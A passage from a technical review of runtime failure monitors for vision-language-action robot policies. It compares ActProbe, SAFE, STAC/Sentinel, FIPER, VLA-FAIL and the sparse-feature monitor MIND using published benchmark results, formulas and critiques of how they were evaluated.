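At each decision, ActProbe standardises TCE and ACM and adds a third number, the share of the allowed time that has passed. An LSTM takes these three numbers, $x_t$, and updates a memory $h_t$ of 32 numbers. A small MLP then computes the failure probability from both:

$$p_t = \sigma(\text{MLP}([h_t; x_t]))$$

The memory lets evidence of slow drift build up over many decisions. The MLP also receives $x_t$ directly, so a sudden jump affects the score immediately. Like SAFE, ActProbe learns from rollouts in which every step is labeled with the final outcome.

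A separate language model turns the task description into 1,024 numbers, once per task, and ActProbe compresses them into the LSTM's initial state. The network can thus learn that movements that are normal when opening a drawer would be a warning sign when pressing a button on a coffee machine. ActProbe has about 24,000 trainable parameters. Judging by the layer sizes that Huang and colleagues list, roughly three quarters of them process the description and about 5,500 process the actions.

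The alarm sounds when the highest probability so far exceeds a single conformal threshold, which, unlike SAFE's, stays constant during the rollout.

ActProbe is also very small. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* measured 7 seconds of training and 0.09 megabytes of memory, against 6.3 megabytes for SAFE's MLP and 26.2 for its LSTM. The difference hardly matters on a computer that already runs a VLA with billions of parameters. For most users, ActProbe's practical advantage is that it needs no access to the VLA's internals.

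### The makers' comparison with SAFE

Huang and colleagues recorded up to 50 rollouts per task in five settings, two using LIBERO-10 and three using RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. One of the policies was GR00T, NVIDIA's VLA for humanoid robots. They measured early prediction by computing the ROC-AUC from each monitor's highest score in the first quarter of each rollout.

| ROC-AUC, first quarter | ActProbe, seen tasks | SAFE's MLP, seen tasks | ActProbe, unseen tasks | SAFE's MLP, unseen tasks |
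|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 80.1% | 77.3% | 71.4% | 58.9% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 73.8% | 67.9% |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 77.4% | 74.2% | 76.3% | 61.5% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, short tasks | 70.0% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, long tasks | 82.7% | 74.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Average | 77.3% | 76.2% | 73.8% | 64.8% |

ActProbe averaged 75.8% over all nine results, 4.6 points above the next-best monitor, SAFE's MLP. Nearly all of that lead comes from unseen tasks, where ActProbe was 9.0 points ahead. In the four settings with both kinds of task, ActProbe averaged about 2 points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones, while SAFE's MLP averaged almost 12 points lower. Huang and colleagues argue that hidden states mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a small network trained on a few tasks partly learns what those scenes look like.

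SAFE, which uses hidden states, did better than ActProbe on seen tasks in two settings. With OpenVLA, SAFE's MLP scored 80.9% and ActProbe scored 76.3%. With π0.5 on short kitchen tasks, SAFE's LSTM had the best result at 74.9%, and ActProbe scored 70.0%.

The advantage on unseen tasks seems to come more from the actions than from the network. STAC-Single, a simplified version of a monitor called STAC, also measures disagreement between overlapping chunks but needs no training. In the three settings where it applies, it averaged 68.3% on unseen tasks, compared with 63.8% for SAFE's MLP.

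In an earlier round of experiments, Huang and colleagues also gave the network the gripper's position and velocity, which did not help. On unseen tasks, the ROC-AUC fell from 73.0% to 62.6% with OpenVLA and from 73.3% to 68.9% with GR00T, and it did not change with π0. Khatiri and colleagues saw a similar result when they added coordinates to the drone's heading. With TCE and ACM alone, the unseen-task scores for π0 and GR00T in that earlier round differed by about 3 points from those in the table, so a lead of a point or two means little.

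The measure is also flawed because the first quarter depends on how long each rollout lasted, whereas SAFE cut all rollouts of a task to the same length. If the limit is 100 decisions and a successful rollout takes 40, its first quarter is 10 decisions long, while a failed rollout that runs to the limit has a first quarter of 25. The failed rollout has more chances to produce a high score, and ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input. This may have raised the measured performance of all the monitors, though not necessarily by the same amount. The effect must be large on whole rollouts, which would help explain why ActProbe's ROC-AUC on unseen OpenVLA tasks reached 99.1% there.

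### Three tests by other teams

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) removed the effect of rollout length by scoring all 1,400 rollouts after the same number of actions, before any had finished. They ran OpenVLA on ten tabletop tasks with altered cameras, lighting, object layouts and other conditions, and tested each monitor on tasks it had not trained on. ActProbe led SAFE's MLP by 76.0% to 72.9% after 30 actions and by 81.3% to 80.6% after 60, so both leads were much smaller than 9 points.

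Their own monitor, a simple classifier that combines action statistics with hidden states and the type of alteration, reached 85.0% after 60 actions. It fell to 79.1% without the hidden states and to 83.4% without the action statistics. The hidden states therefore contributed more, but the action statistics added information that the hidden states lacked.

*FailureSpot* tests separately how well a monitor tells failed rollouts from successful ones and how well it tells the steps after a failure has begun from normal steps. A single score for each rollout mixes up these two abilities. With π0 on unseen tasks, after both monitors had trained on only three tasks, ActProbe was about as good as SAFE's MLP at identifying failed rollouts (69.5% to 67.7%) but far worse at identifying failing steps (55.4% to 76.6%). With OpenVLA, the two were almost equal at identifying failing steps.

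ActProbe did worst on the early-warning measure used to test VLA-TuG, scoring below both versions of SAFE in all ten simulated comparisons. With π0.5 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, it scored 26.7%, while SAFE's MLP and LSTM versions scored 39.9% and 34.9%. On tasks that required a missing skill, it scored 13.6%, less than the 20% expected from raising alarms at random at the start. The measure penalizes a monitor whose score tends to rise over time, because a false alarm counts whenever it sounds, but a correct alarm counts only if it comes before the failure.

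The kinds of failure probably explain some of this result. In the largest set of tasks in that test, the robot went for the wrong object in 37% of the failures and took the right object to the wrong place in another 12%. An arm can do either with smooth, consistent movements. As Gupta points out, no monitor that receives only actions can detect that a valid movement is towards the wrong target. ActProbe also receives the task description, but not the objects' locations.

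All three teams compared ActProbe with their own detectors, so none had a reason to tune it especially carefully. However, VLA-TuG's developers trained ActProbe with the recipe from its public code. The tests support the claim that planned actions contain a useful early signal, but not the claim that ActProbe is generally better than SAFE on new tasks.

### The wrong description can reverse the score

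ActProbe depends heavily on the task description, although it is presented as a pure action-space detector. One probe was trained on each of five categories of GR00T's kitchen tasks, and the description was then changed at test time.

| ROC-AUC, first quarter | ActProbe, correct description | Description from the same category | Description from another category | No description | SAFE's MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
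| Coffee | 82.3% | 75.2% | 40.0% | 62.8% | 77.4% |
| Opening | 83.0% | 78.2% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| Pick and place | 72.5% | 68.9% | 59.2% | 61.2% | 68.5% |
| Turning appliances on or off | 81.3% | 81.6% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Closing | 64.9% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 64.4% | 39.6% |

With a description from another category, the score for coffee tasks fell from 82.3% to 40.0%, well below chance, and the score for opening tasks fell to 49.1%. The description determines which movements count as normal for the network, so a wrong one can presumably make a normal rollout look abnormal and a stalled one look normal.

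The exact wording of the task description seems to matter less. A description of a different task from the same category still worked well, and for closing tasks it worked better than the correct description. Tasks unlike any in training are a bigger risk, because the network has never learned how their descriptions relate to movement.

Without a description, ActProbe averages 67.3% over the five categories, compared with 76.8% with the correct one and 65.7% for SAFE's MLP. The 1.6-point lead over SAFE comes from the closing tasks, on which SAFE did worse than chance. ActProbe is still black-box, because the robot's operator already has the description, but it needs more than the planned actions alone.

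### Moving to other tasks, another policy and a real robot

Probes trained on pick-and-place tasks transferred well to held-out tasks within the simulator. Huang and colleagues trained probes on a growing number of pick-and-place tasks and tested them on five held-out tasks from across the kitchen categories. Probes trained on the full set reached an average ROC-AUC of 86% over GR00T and π0.5. Five tasks are a small sample, but the result suggests that developers don't need to record failures for every kind of task.

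Transferring a probe to another policy was harder. A probe trained on GR00T and applied unchanged to π0.5, in the same simulator, scored between 58.1% and 70.2%, depending on the category of task. That is above chance, and SAFE's detectors would have needed refitting because the two policies have different hidden states. But at 58.1%, the probe ranks a success as riskier than a failure in about 42 of 100 random pairs. STAC-Single scored 62.3% and 66.0% on π0.5's seen and unseen short tasks without any training, so little of what the probe learned from GR00T may have carried over.

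In the hardest test, Huang and colleagues ran GR00T on a Unitree G1-D, a two-armed humanoid robot, although the training rollouts came from a simulated Franka arm. The robot had to pick up an object and place it in a dish, with 12 attempts for a yellow pear and 12 for a milk carton. They then ran the monitors on the recordings, using thresholds from simulation. A verdict was correct if the monitor raised an alarm during a failure or raised none during a success.

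| Correct verdicts | ActProbe | SAFE's MLP | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pear | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Milk carton | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

ActProbe did best, but more than half of its 24 verdicts were wrong. Tossing a coin would get 12 right on average. A monitor that always raised an alarm would be right on every failure, and one that never did would be right on every success, so one of the two would get at least 12 right. ActProbe was therefore no use as a warning system for this robot at the threshold it had.

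The signals may be better than these totals suggest. STAC-Single was wrong 23 times out of 24, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. This could have happened if nearly all the attempts failed and the simulated threshold was too high for the new robot, so that the monitor almost never raised an alarm. That is a guess, because the published results give only the number of correct verdicts, not how many attempts succeeded. If it is right, a few dozen real successes might be enough to set a workable threshold, as the results of Rajaprakash and colleagues with SAFE also suggest.

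ActProbe has been more useful in training, where a false alarm wastes only a little simulated time. Huang and colleagues used it to stop attempts that it predicted would fail, and GR00T reached its usual success rate on one simulated task with 2.9 times fewer interactions. Part of that saving came from starting a new attempt as soon as one succeeded. They also retrained the monitor after every policy update.

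## Gray-box monitors that resample the policy or combine signals

ActProbe compares one action chunk with the next, but each chunk is only one of many that the policy could have produced. π0 and similar policies start each chunk from random numbers, so the same camera image can lead to a chunk that passes a cup on the left or on the right. A monitor that can query the policy repeatedly can examine the spread of possible chunks. Other gray-box monitors combine the policy's outputs with a signal from inside it. The extra access helps in some tests, but the gains are smaller and less consistent than the headline averages suggest.

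### Comparing batches of plans

Agia and colleagues published Sentinel, a monitor that resamples the policy, in 2024. Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), restates the method and its results. At every decision, a part of Sentinel called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) samples a batch of action chunks from the policy and compares it with the previous batch over the timesteps that both cover.

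One way to compare them is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $a_1, \ldots, a_B$ be the old plans and $b_1, \ldots, b_B$ the new ones, and let $k$ be a similarity that runs from 0 for very different plans to 1 for identical ones. The squared discrepancy is

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,a_j) + \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}k(b_i,b_j) - \frac{2}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,b_j)$$

In an invented example, plans that pass a cup on the same side have a similarity of 1, and plans that pass it on opposite sides have a similarity of 0.

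| Old plans | New plans | $\hat D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All right | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 2 |

In the top row, the policy remains equally likely to take either route, so STAC finds no change. A monitor that samples only one plan per decision might draw a left-hand plan and then a right-hand one, and wrongly flag a change. In the middle row, the policy has settled on one route, which is harmless but still raises the score. The bottom row shows a real reversal from one route to the other.

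STAC adds up these distances over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a conformal threshold. The method needs no recorded failures. Agia calibrated it on successful rollouts, using 50 per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot, and allowed a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Erratic failures and steady failures

A robot that confidently puts a cup on the wrong shelf, or stops and keeps planning to stay still, produces consistent plans, so STAC misses these failures. Sentinel therefore also sends the camera video recorded so far to a general vision-language model. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit, so that the model can judge whether the robot is likely to finish. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the model detects a failure.

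The two detectors also suit different deadlines. An erratic arm can hit something within a second or two, but a stalled arm usually doesn't need an immediate response. OpenAI's GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, far too slow for an erratic arm. When it received only the latest image instead of the video, it judged every successful rollout in one simulated task to be a failure.

In that task, two mobile robots had to close a box, sometimes one of an unfamiliar size. The other results below come from a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, with 10 successes and 10 failures.

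| | Failures caught | Successes with no alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, STAC | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Closing a box, GPT-4o | 77% | 91% | 87% |
| Closing a box, Sentinel | 100% | 87% | 91% |
| Pushing a chair, STAC | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Pushing a chair, GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Pushing a chair, Sentinel | 100% | 90% | 95% |

The failures in this box test were mostly erratic. Adding GPT-4o to STAC caught the last 1% of them but more than doubled the false alarms and lowered accuracy by five points. In a separate simulated test with mostly steady failures, STAC alone caught 44%, while Sentinel caught 93% with a 7% rise in false alarms. An engineer who expects both kinds of failure has good reason to run both detectors, but STAC alone is the better choice for erratic failures only.

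On the chair task, Sentinel was no more accurate than GPT-4o alone, since it caught one more failure but raised one more false alarm. Its alarms came earlier, at 9.6 seconds on average instead of 12.9. GPT-4o alone is a black-box monitor because it needs only the camera and a task description, so in this small test, repeatedly querying the policy made the alarms earlier but no more accurate. GPT-4o is long out of date, and a current model would probably do better.

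STAC's clearest success was with unfamiliar boxes that the policy handled well. Agia also tested detectors that measured how far the camera images were from those in successful rollouts. Three of these raised a false alarm in every successful rollout with an unfamiliar box, while STAC raised no alarm in 93% of them.

### What the samples cost and what they buy

The original STAC drew 256 chunks per decision. This was feasible for the small policies in those experiments because a graphics processor can compute their chunks in parallel, but a large VLA uses most of the processor for a single chunk. *SAFE* reports that drawing 10 samples instead of one made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower. At those rates, a policy that normally takes 100 milliseconds would take 152 or 221 milliseconds, which is too long for a robot that needs a new chunk every 120 milliseconds.

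Drawing more samples did not consistently improve predictions in tests on VLAs. The same study compared STAC, using 10 samples, with STAC-Single, which draws one. On unseen tasks, the extra samples raised the ROC-AUC from 81.2% to 85.3% with π0-FAST, but lowered it from 69.4% to 47.9% with π0 and from 70.4% to 62.2% in SimplerEnv.

Seligmann and colleagues found similar results on real robots. They ran six tasks with π0.5 and with X-VLA, a smaller VLA, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the monitor catches more failures. Across the twelve combinations of task and model, STAC with 32 samples averaged 63%, while the chunk-consistency score in VLA-FAIL, which uses only the chunks that the policy produces anyway, averaged 89%. STAC's scores also varied widely. With X-VLA, it scored almost 100% in simulation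 and 48% on the real robot.

A likely reason is the harmless commitment in the middle row of the example. If the robot has just executed part of a plan to pass the cup on the right, and the next plan also goes right, the single-sample score stays low. STAC still compares the new plans with left-hand alternatives the robot never carried out. Seligmann and colleagues suggest this explanation, but the two scores also differ in how they smooth and scale the inconsistency, so the number of samples may not fully explain the difference. Agia found the opposite in a small simulated task with several valid routes, where a simple distance between sampled plans did worse than a statistical one.

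Another problem is that the running total rises even in good rollouts, so a failed rollout can cross the fixed threshold just by lasting longer. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that running totals identified failures mostly by the length of the rollout, and therefore late. They tested STAC on recordings from PushT, a task from the Sentinel experiments in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. With a sliding window instead of a running total, STAC's balanced accuracy was 71%, whereas Agia reports over 90%. The two tests also used different methods to set thresholds, so the window may not explain the whole gap.

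### Novel images and scattered plans

Before anyone combined signals in this way, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine separate scores, none of which was trained on failures. Five used only the observations, two used only the actions, and two used both. Learned scores mostly did better than fixed formulas. The best was logpZO, in which a network learns to convert familiar observations into random noise vectors of a typical length. Unfamiliar observations produce unusually long vectors.

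logpZO ignores the actions, which Römer and colleagues considered a weakness, because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's plans are also scattered.

For the observations, FIPER uses random network distillation. The policy's own image encoder $h$ condenses the observation $o_t$ into a vector. A network $g$ with fixed random weights turns that vector into a list of numbers, and a second network $f$ learns from successful rollouts to produce the same list. The score is the gap between them:

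$$s_t = \lVert f(h(o_t)) - g(h(o_t)) \rVert$$

The gap is small for observations like those in training and tends to be larger for others, because $f$ was not trained to match $g$ on them.

For the plans, FIPER draws between 30 and 256 chunks at each decision. It divides space into small cells, counts how many of the plans put the gripper in each cell at a given future moment, and computes the entropy from the shares $p_c$:

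$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

It then adds up the entropies over all moments in the chunk. Entropy works better than variance for a policy with several good options. In an invented example, 16 plans put the gripper 10 cm to the left of a cup and 16 put it 10 cm to the right, giving a variance of 100 cm² and an entropy of 1 bit. If the 32 plans were instead spread evenly over eight cells between those two points, the policy would be more uncertain, but the variance would fall to about 33 cm² while the entropy would rise to 3 bits.

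FIPER sums each score over a sliding window so that a single odd image does not trigger an alarm, then compares the sums with two separate thresholds. Römer and colleagues trained and calibrated it on 50 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on real robots.

| Balanced accuracy | Novelty alone | Entropy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks, simulated | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks, simulated | 70% | 73% | 73% |
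| PushT, simulated | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope, real | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Pushing a chair, real | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Average | 67% | 74% | 78% |

The average gain of four points over entropy alone comes almost entirely from a 16-point gain on the chair task. That task had 20 test rollouts, about 13 of them successes, and both versions caught every failure, so the gain amounts to about four fewer false alarms. In simulation, with 1,500 test rollouts, the second signal added one point on one task and nothing on the other two.

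Some of the gain may also come from tuning. Römer and colleagues chose each monitor's window length by its results on these same tasks, and FIPER had two window lengths to tune, while the others had one. They chose 25 and 50 decisions for FIPER. A rollout of the chair task, where FIPER gained most, lasts at most 22 decisions, so both windows always covered every decision so far and FIPER's scores were running totals.

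Adding novelty cancelled some false alarms, lowering the false-alarm rate from 44% to 35%, and the monitor still caught 92% of failures on average. Novelty without entropy gave a false-alarm rate of 55%. Römer and colleagues also tried raising an alarm when either score was high. With the same kind of threshold, that version caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successes.

The conformal guarantee does not cover the version of FIPER with the 35% false-alarm rate. That version, which gave the best results, used a simpler threshold that changes over time and raises the alarm more readily. With a proper conformal band, FIPER had the same balanced accuracy of 78%, but it caught only 72% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. It also raised its alarms later, on average 47% of the way through the time limit instead of 30%. The 16% rate still exceeds the 1% to 10% that the band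 was supposed to allow, because the test rollouts included objects and positions that the calibration rollouts did not.

### Raising an alarm when either signal is high

VLA-FAIL combines its two signals the other way round, and raises an alarm when either one crosses its threshold. One is the consistency of successive chunks. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the features $f$ before the policy's last layer and their average $\mu$ over the fine-tuning data:

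$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $d^2$ is only 4.2, since they normally rise together, but if one is two above and the other two below, $d^2$ is 80. VLA-FAIL computes $d^2$ for each action position in the chunk and keeps the largest value.

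The two signals tend to catch different failures. Seligmann and colleagues found that chunk consistency worked well when the arm became jerky, while the feature distance worked better when the arm kept retrying the same movement or fell back on a default movement that did not fit the scene. The feature distance also tended to raise alarms earlier.

The table averages their results on real robots. The middle row leaves out π0.5 on a task with cups because the published figures for that combination are identical to those for X-VLA. Detection time here combines how late the alarms come with how many failures the monitor misses, over a range of precision levels, and lower is better.

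| | Chunk consistency | Feature distance | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 89% | 82% | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold | 80% | 73% | 85% |
| Detection time | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Adding the feature distance made the monitor slightly worse by the precision-recall measure. In 20 tests, 12 on real robots and 8 in simulation, the combination scored higher than the better of its two signals four times, the same twice and lower 14 times. The worst case was a kitchen task with π0.5, where chunk consistency alone scored 99% and the combination scored 74%. The combined score is high whenever either signal is high, so a poor signal adds its false alarms to those of a good one.

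An engineer cannot know beforehand which signal will work better, so combining them can help guard against choosing the worse one. Seligmann and colleagues say that only the combination is reliable across tasks. On the real robots, though, its lowest score was only three percentage points higher than the lowest for chunk consistency alone (63% versus 60%).

The middle row is the best evidence for combining signals. Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold from 20 successful runs and allowed 5% false alarms, which made both thresholds conservative. When π0.5 stacked T-shaped blocks, chunk consistency caught 35% of the failures, the feature distance caught 53%, and the two together caught 66%, all without a false alarm.

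That comparison is a little unfair to the single signals, however. If two alarms $A$ and $B$ each sound in at most 5% of successes, then

$$P(A \text{ or } B) \le P(A) + P(B) \le 10\%$$

The combination may therefore raise twice as many false alarms as either signal alone. FIPER avoids this problem because it raises an alarm only when both of its signals do, so it can't raise more false alarms than either signal would alone. With π0.5 on a drawer task, VLA-FAIL's two signals had false-alarm rates of 25% and 12%, and the combination reached 33%. A fair test would also allow chunk consistency a 10% false-alarm rate, but Seligmann and colleagues report only the 5% level.

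Their fixed-threshold results in simulation are harder to use. On one set of tasks with X-VLA, the feature distance detected every failure, but the combination detected only 74%. If the combination raised an alarm whenever the feature distance did, it would also have detected every failure, so presumably the combined score had its own threshold.

The three monitors give only weak evidence that combining two signals works better than using the better one alone. Combining signals helped Sentinel a great deal when steady failures were common but made it less accurate when they were rare. It helped FIPER on one small real test, and VLA-FAIL's advantage depends on the measure used. All three combine their signals with a fixed "and" or "or" rule, so a useless signal counts as much as a good one. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a classifier on labelled failures, which could learn how much weight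 to give each signal, and it did better when it used both hidden states and actions. But it needs recorded failures, which FIPER and VLA-FAIL were designed to work without.

Even with both of its parts, VLA-FAIL would miss some failures. Seligmann and colleagues mention a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instruction while its features and actions look normal, and they suggest adding a vision-language model, as Sentinel does.

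### What each signal costs in portability

The signals differ much more in what they need than in how well they work.

| Signal | Needs during the run | Work for a new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk consistency | One chunk per decision | A new threshold |
| STAC | Many chunks per decision | A new threshold |
| Plan entropy | Many chunks per decision | New cell sizes and a new threshold |
| Vision-language model | Camera video, task description | Little or none |
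| FIPER's novelty score | The policy's image encoder | New successes, a retrained network and a new threshold |
| VLA-FAIL's feature distance | The features before the last layer | A pass over the fine-tuning data and a new threshold |

The feature distance adds only 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77 during the run and 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136. Preparing it for one task took just over an hour of computing. A company without the fine-tuning data can run only the chunk-consistency half, which had a lower balanced accuracy on the real robots but a higher precision-recall score.

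Dropping the novelty score from FIPER lowers performance by about four points on average, and the remaining monitor needs no hidden states. It still has to query the policy dozens of times per decision, and permission for that may be harder to get on a large VLA than access to hidden states. Römer and colleagues did not test FIPER on a large VLA. Seligmann and colleagues tested FIPER's entropy score with 32 samples on real robots, where it averaged 79% on the precision-recall measure, ten points below the single-sample consistency score.

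A user without access to the policy's image encoder could try a public one. Römer and colleagues found that novelty scores computed from raw images were much worse than those computed from the policy's encoder. But in Agia's box-closing test, the policy's encoder had no advantage over two public image networks, CLIP and ResNet. Its novelty score was 78% accurate, and theirs were each 79% accurate. None of the three was good, because they flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box. FIPER's "and" rule is meant to cancel that kind of false alarm.

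Römer and colleagues expect FIPER to work for navigation too, provided that failure is clearly defined and the actions can be expressed as positions in space. A drone's waypoints already meet the second condition. However, they tested FIPER only on manipulation, and MazraehKhatiri's thesis only proposes a gray-box monitor for navigation.

Applying the entropy score to a hand-written planner would also require more than new cell sizes. A planner with no randomness returns the same waypoints every time it receives the same input, so its entropy is always zero, even when a small change in the input would change the route. An engineer would have to disturb the input slightly, for example by shifting the measured obstacle distances by a few centimetres, and check whether the planned route switches to the other side of the obstacle.

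## Sparse internal features that detect a failure and describe it

SAFE and VLA-FAIL raise an alarm when a number exceeds a threshold. An operator can then stop the arm, but can't tell from the alarm whether the arm was about to miss the bowl or drop it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIND, a white-box monitor that splits the hidden state into named parts, such as "gripper closing next". When MIND raises an alarm, it also lists the parts that contributed most. It detects failures about as well as a monitor that reads the whole hidden state, so its advantage depends on whether the names are accurate and useful.

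### Splitting a hidden state into features

A hidden state in OpenVLA has 4,096 coordinates, and nearly all of them are non-zero at nearly every step. The policy represents far more than 4,096 quantities, so they cannot each have their own coordinate. Each one is spread over several coordinates that also encode other quantities, which researchers call superposition.

A hidden state with only two coordinates could represent three features: "closing next" as (1, 0), "near the bowl" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "bowl grasped" as (−0.5, −0.87). A first coordinate of −0.5 could come from either of the last two. The two coordinates together show which features are present, provided that few of the three are present at once. If all three are present equally, they add up to (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

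A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from recorded hidden states. It turns a hidden state $x$ into $m$ feature activations $\alpha_i$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \gamma_i\max(0,\; v_i^\top x + b_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = \alpha_1(x)\,u_1 + \dots + \alpha_m(x)\,u_m + b_0$$

The maximum replaces negative numbers with zero, $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\gamma_i$ sets its scale. The autoencoder learns these together with the weights $v_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $b_0$. Training minimises

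$$L(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x)$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength. In the example above, "near the bowl" at strength 1 rebuilds (−0.5, 0.87). Setting "near the bowl" to strength 2 and the other two features to strength 1 gives the same result, because equal amounts of all three cancel. The second term is $\lambda$ for the first solution and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training leads towards the first.

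MIND uses four times as many features as the hidden state has coordinates (16,384 for OpenVLA), and about 50 of them are active at a time. The autoencoder learns without labels, but it loses some information. On one set of tasks, it left unexplained 22% of the variation in hidden states from new starting positions.

Even a small reconstruction error can lower a policy's success rate. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's hidden states with reconstructions that kept at least 91% of the variation. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to 35% at the last layer and to almost zero at three earlier layers, while π0.5's stayed above 95%. MIND never writes its reconstruction back into the policy, so it cannot disrupt the robot this way, but its features may omit information that OpenVLA needs.

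### How a feature gets its name

Ahmed and colleagues explain MIND with a toy vector of six feature activations, $g = (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5)$. The robot's task is to pick up a black bowl.

| Feature | Name | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| $g_2$ | Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| $g_3$ | Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| $g_4$ | Bowl grasped | 0 |
| $g_5$ | Bowl lifted | 0 |
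| $g_6$ | Arm going down next | 0.5 |

The arm is still descending and the policy is about to close the gripper, but $g_2$, the feature for being near the bowl, is off. An observer would see the gripper close short of the bowl, but could not tell whether the policy had misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If it had misjudged the position, $g_2$ would presumably be on, so MIND reports an early closure decision.

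The names come from a list of concepts fixed in advance. Some describe the robot's state, such as "bowl grasped", and others its next action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each is true. A feature fires when its activation exceeds a set level, and two ratios measure how well concept $c$ fits it:

$$P = \frac{\text{firings while } c \text{ is true}}{\text{all firings}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{firings while } c \text{ is true}}{\text{all moments when } c \text{ is true}}$$

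A concept can serve as a feature's name if precision $P$ is at least 90%, recall $R$ is at least 5% and the feature has fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. Suppose a feature fires 200 times, 190 of them just before the gripper closes, and the recordings contain 1,000 such moments. The precision is 95% and the recall is 19%, so the feature can be named "gripper closing next".

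The name must then pass the same test on held-out episodes, where the feature must fire in at least five episodes, with no more than half of its firings in any one. For OpenVLA, the held-out episodes included new starting positions and a task not used for fitting or naming. Features kept their names on these episodes, but no raw coordinate, individual neuron, random direction or feature of an untrained copy of OpenVLA received one. Some raw coordinates were meaningful, however, in the part of LingBot-VLA that produces actions, where they received names for up to 29 of 74 concepts on one task, compared with 37 to 39 for the sparse features.

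The recall required to name a feature is low, which weakens any explanation based on an inactive feature. A feature named "bowl grasped" can be inactive in 95% of the moments when the gripper holds the bowl. Several features often share a name, which reduces the problem, but an active closing feature is better evidence than an inactive grasping one.

### Forcing a feature on

A feature that reliably activates before a movement may not cause it. To test for causation, Ahmed and colleagues clamped decision features in simulation, holding each at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation while the policy controlled the arm. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, clamping raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%, and the arm moved 5 to 22 centimetres in that direction within 20 steps. For the other two, both downward movements, the share rose from about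 35% to only 68% and 54%. Clamping other features or a random direction never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points.

Clamping features in π0.5 pushed the arm the wrong way. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Clamping another feature, which fired mostly during movements other than +x but was too weakly linked to −x to be named for it, raised the share of +x steps to 100% and made the robot fail every task. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this reversal to how π0.5 encodes decisions, because directions learned from labelled examples had the same reversed effect. An engineer could still use a feature's name to predict the arm's next movement, but would need to check which way the feature pushes the arm before using it to make corrections.

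Jin and colleagues also found that switching off single features affected some policies much more than others. In OpenVLA, removing features that changed at key moments of a movement lowered the success rate from 68% to 49% on average. Removing such features made almost no difference in the vision-language part of π0.5, but usually reduced success to nearly zero in the part that produces actions. On a real arm, they limited the strength of such edits because strong ones could cause large and dangerous movements.

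The clamping tests in MIND cover only decisions, so they don't show that the policy uses "near the bowl" or "bowl grasped". The diagnosis of an early closure also depends on these.

### An alarm that divides into names

For each named feature, MIND records whether it is on now, the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on, and how many times it switched on or off in the last 16 frames. These numbers form a vector $z_t$, and the alarm score is their weighted sum plus a constant, $s_t = w^\top z_t + w_0$. The alarm sounds when the score stays above its threshold for three frames in a row.

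SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as failure, but MIND learns only from the steps after the failure's onset. Ahmed and colleagues define the onset as the earlier of two points: the last time the robot drops the object, and the step by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached the stage that the failed rollout never reaches.

Because the score is a sum, its difference from the average score $\bar{s}$ of successful frames divides exactly into one term per number:

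$$s_t-\bar{s}=\sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j}-\bar{z}_j)$$

With made-up weights, the gripper that closes too early might give these terms:

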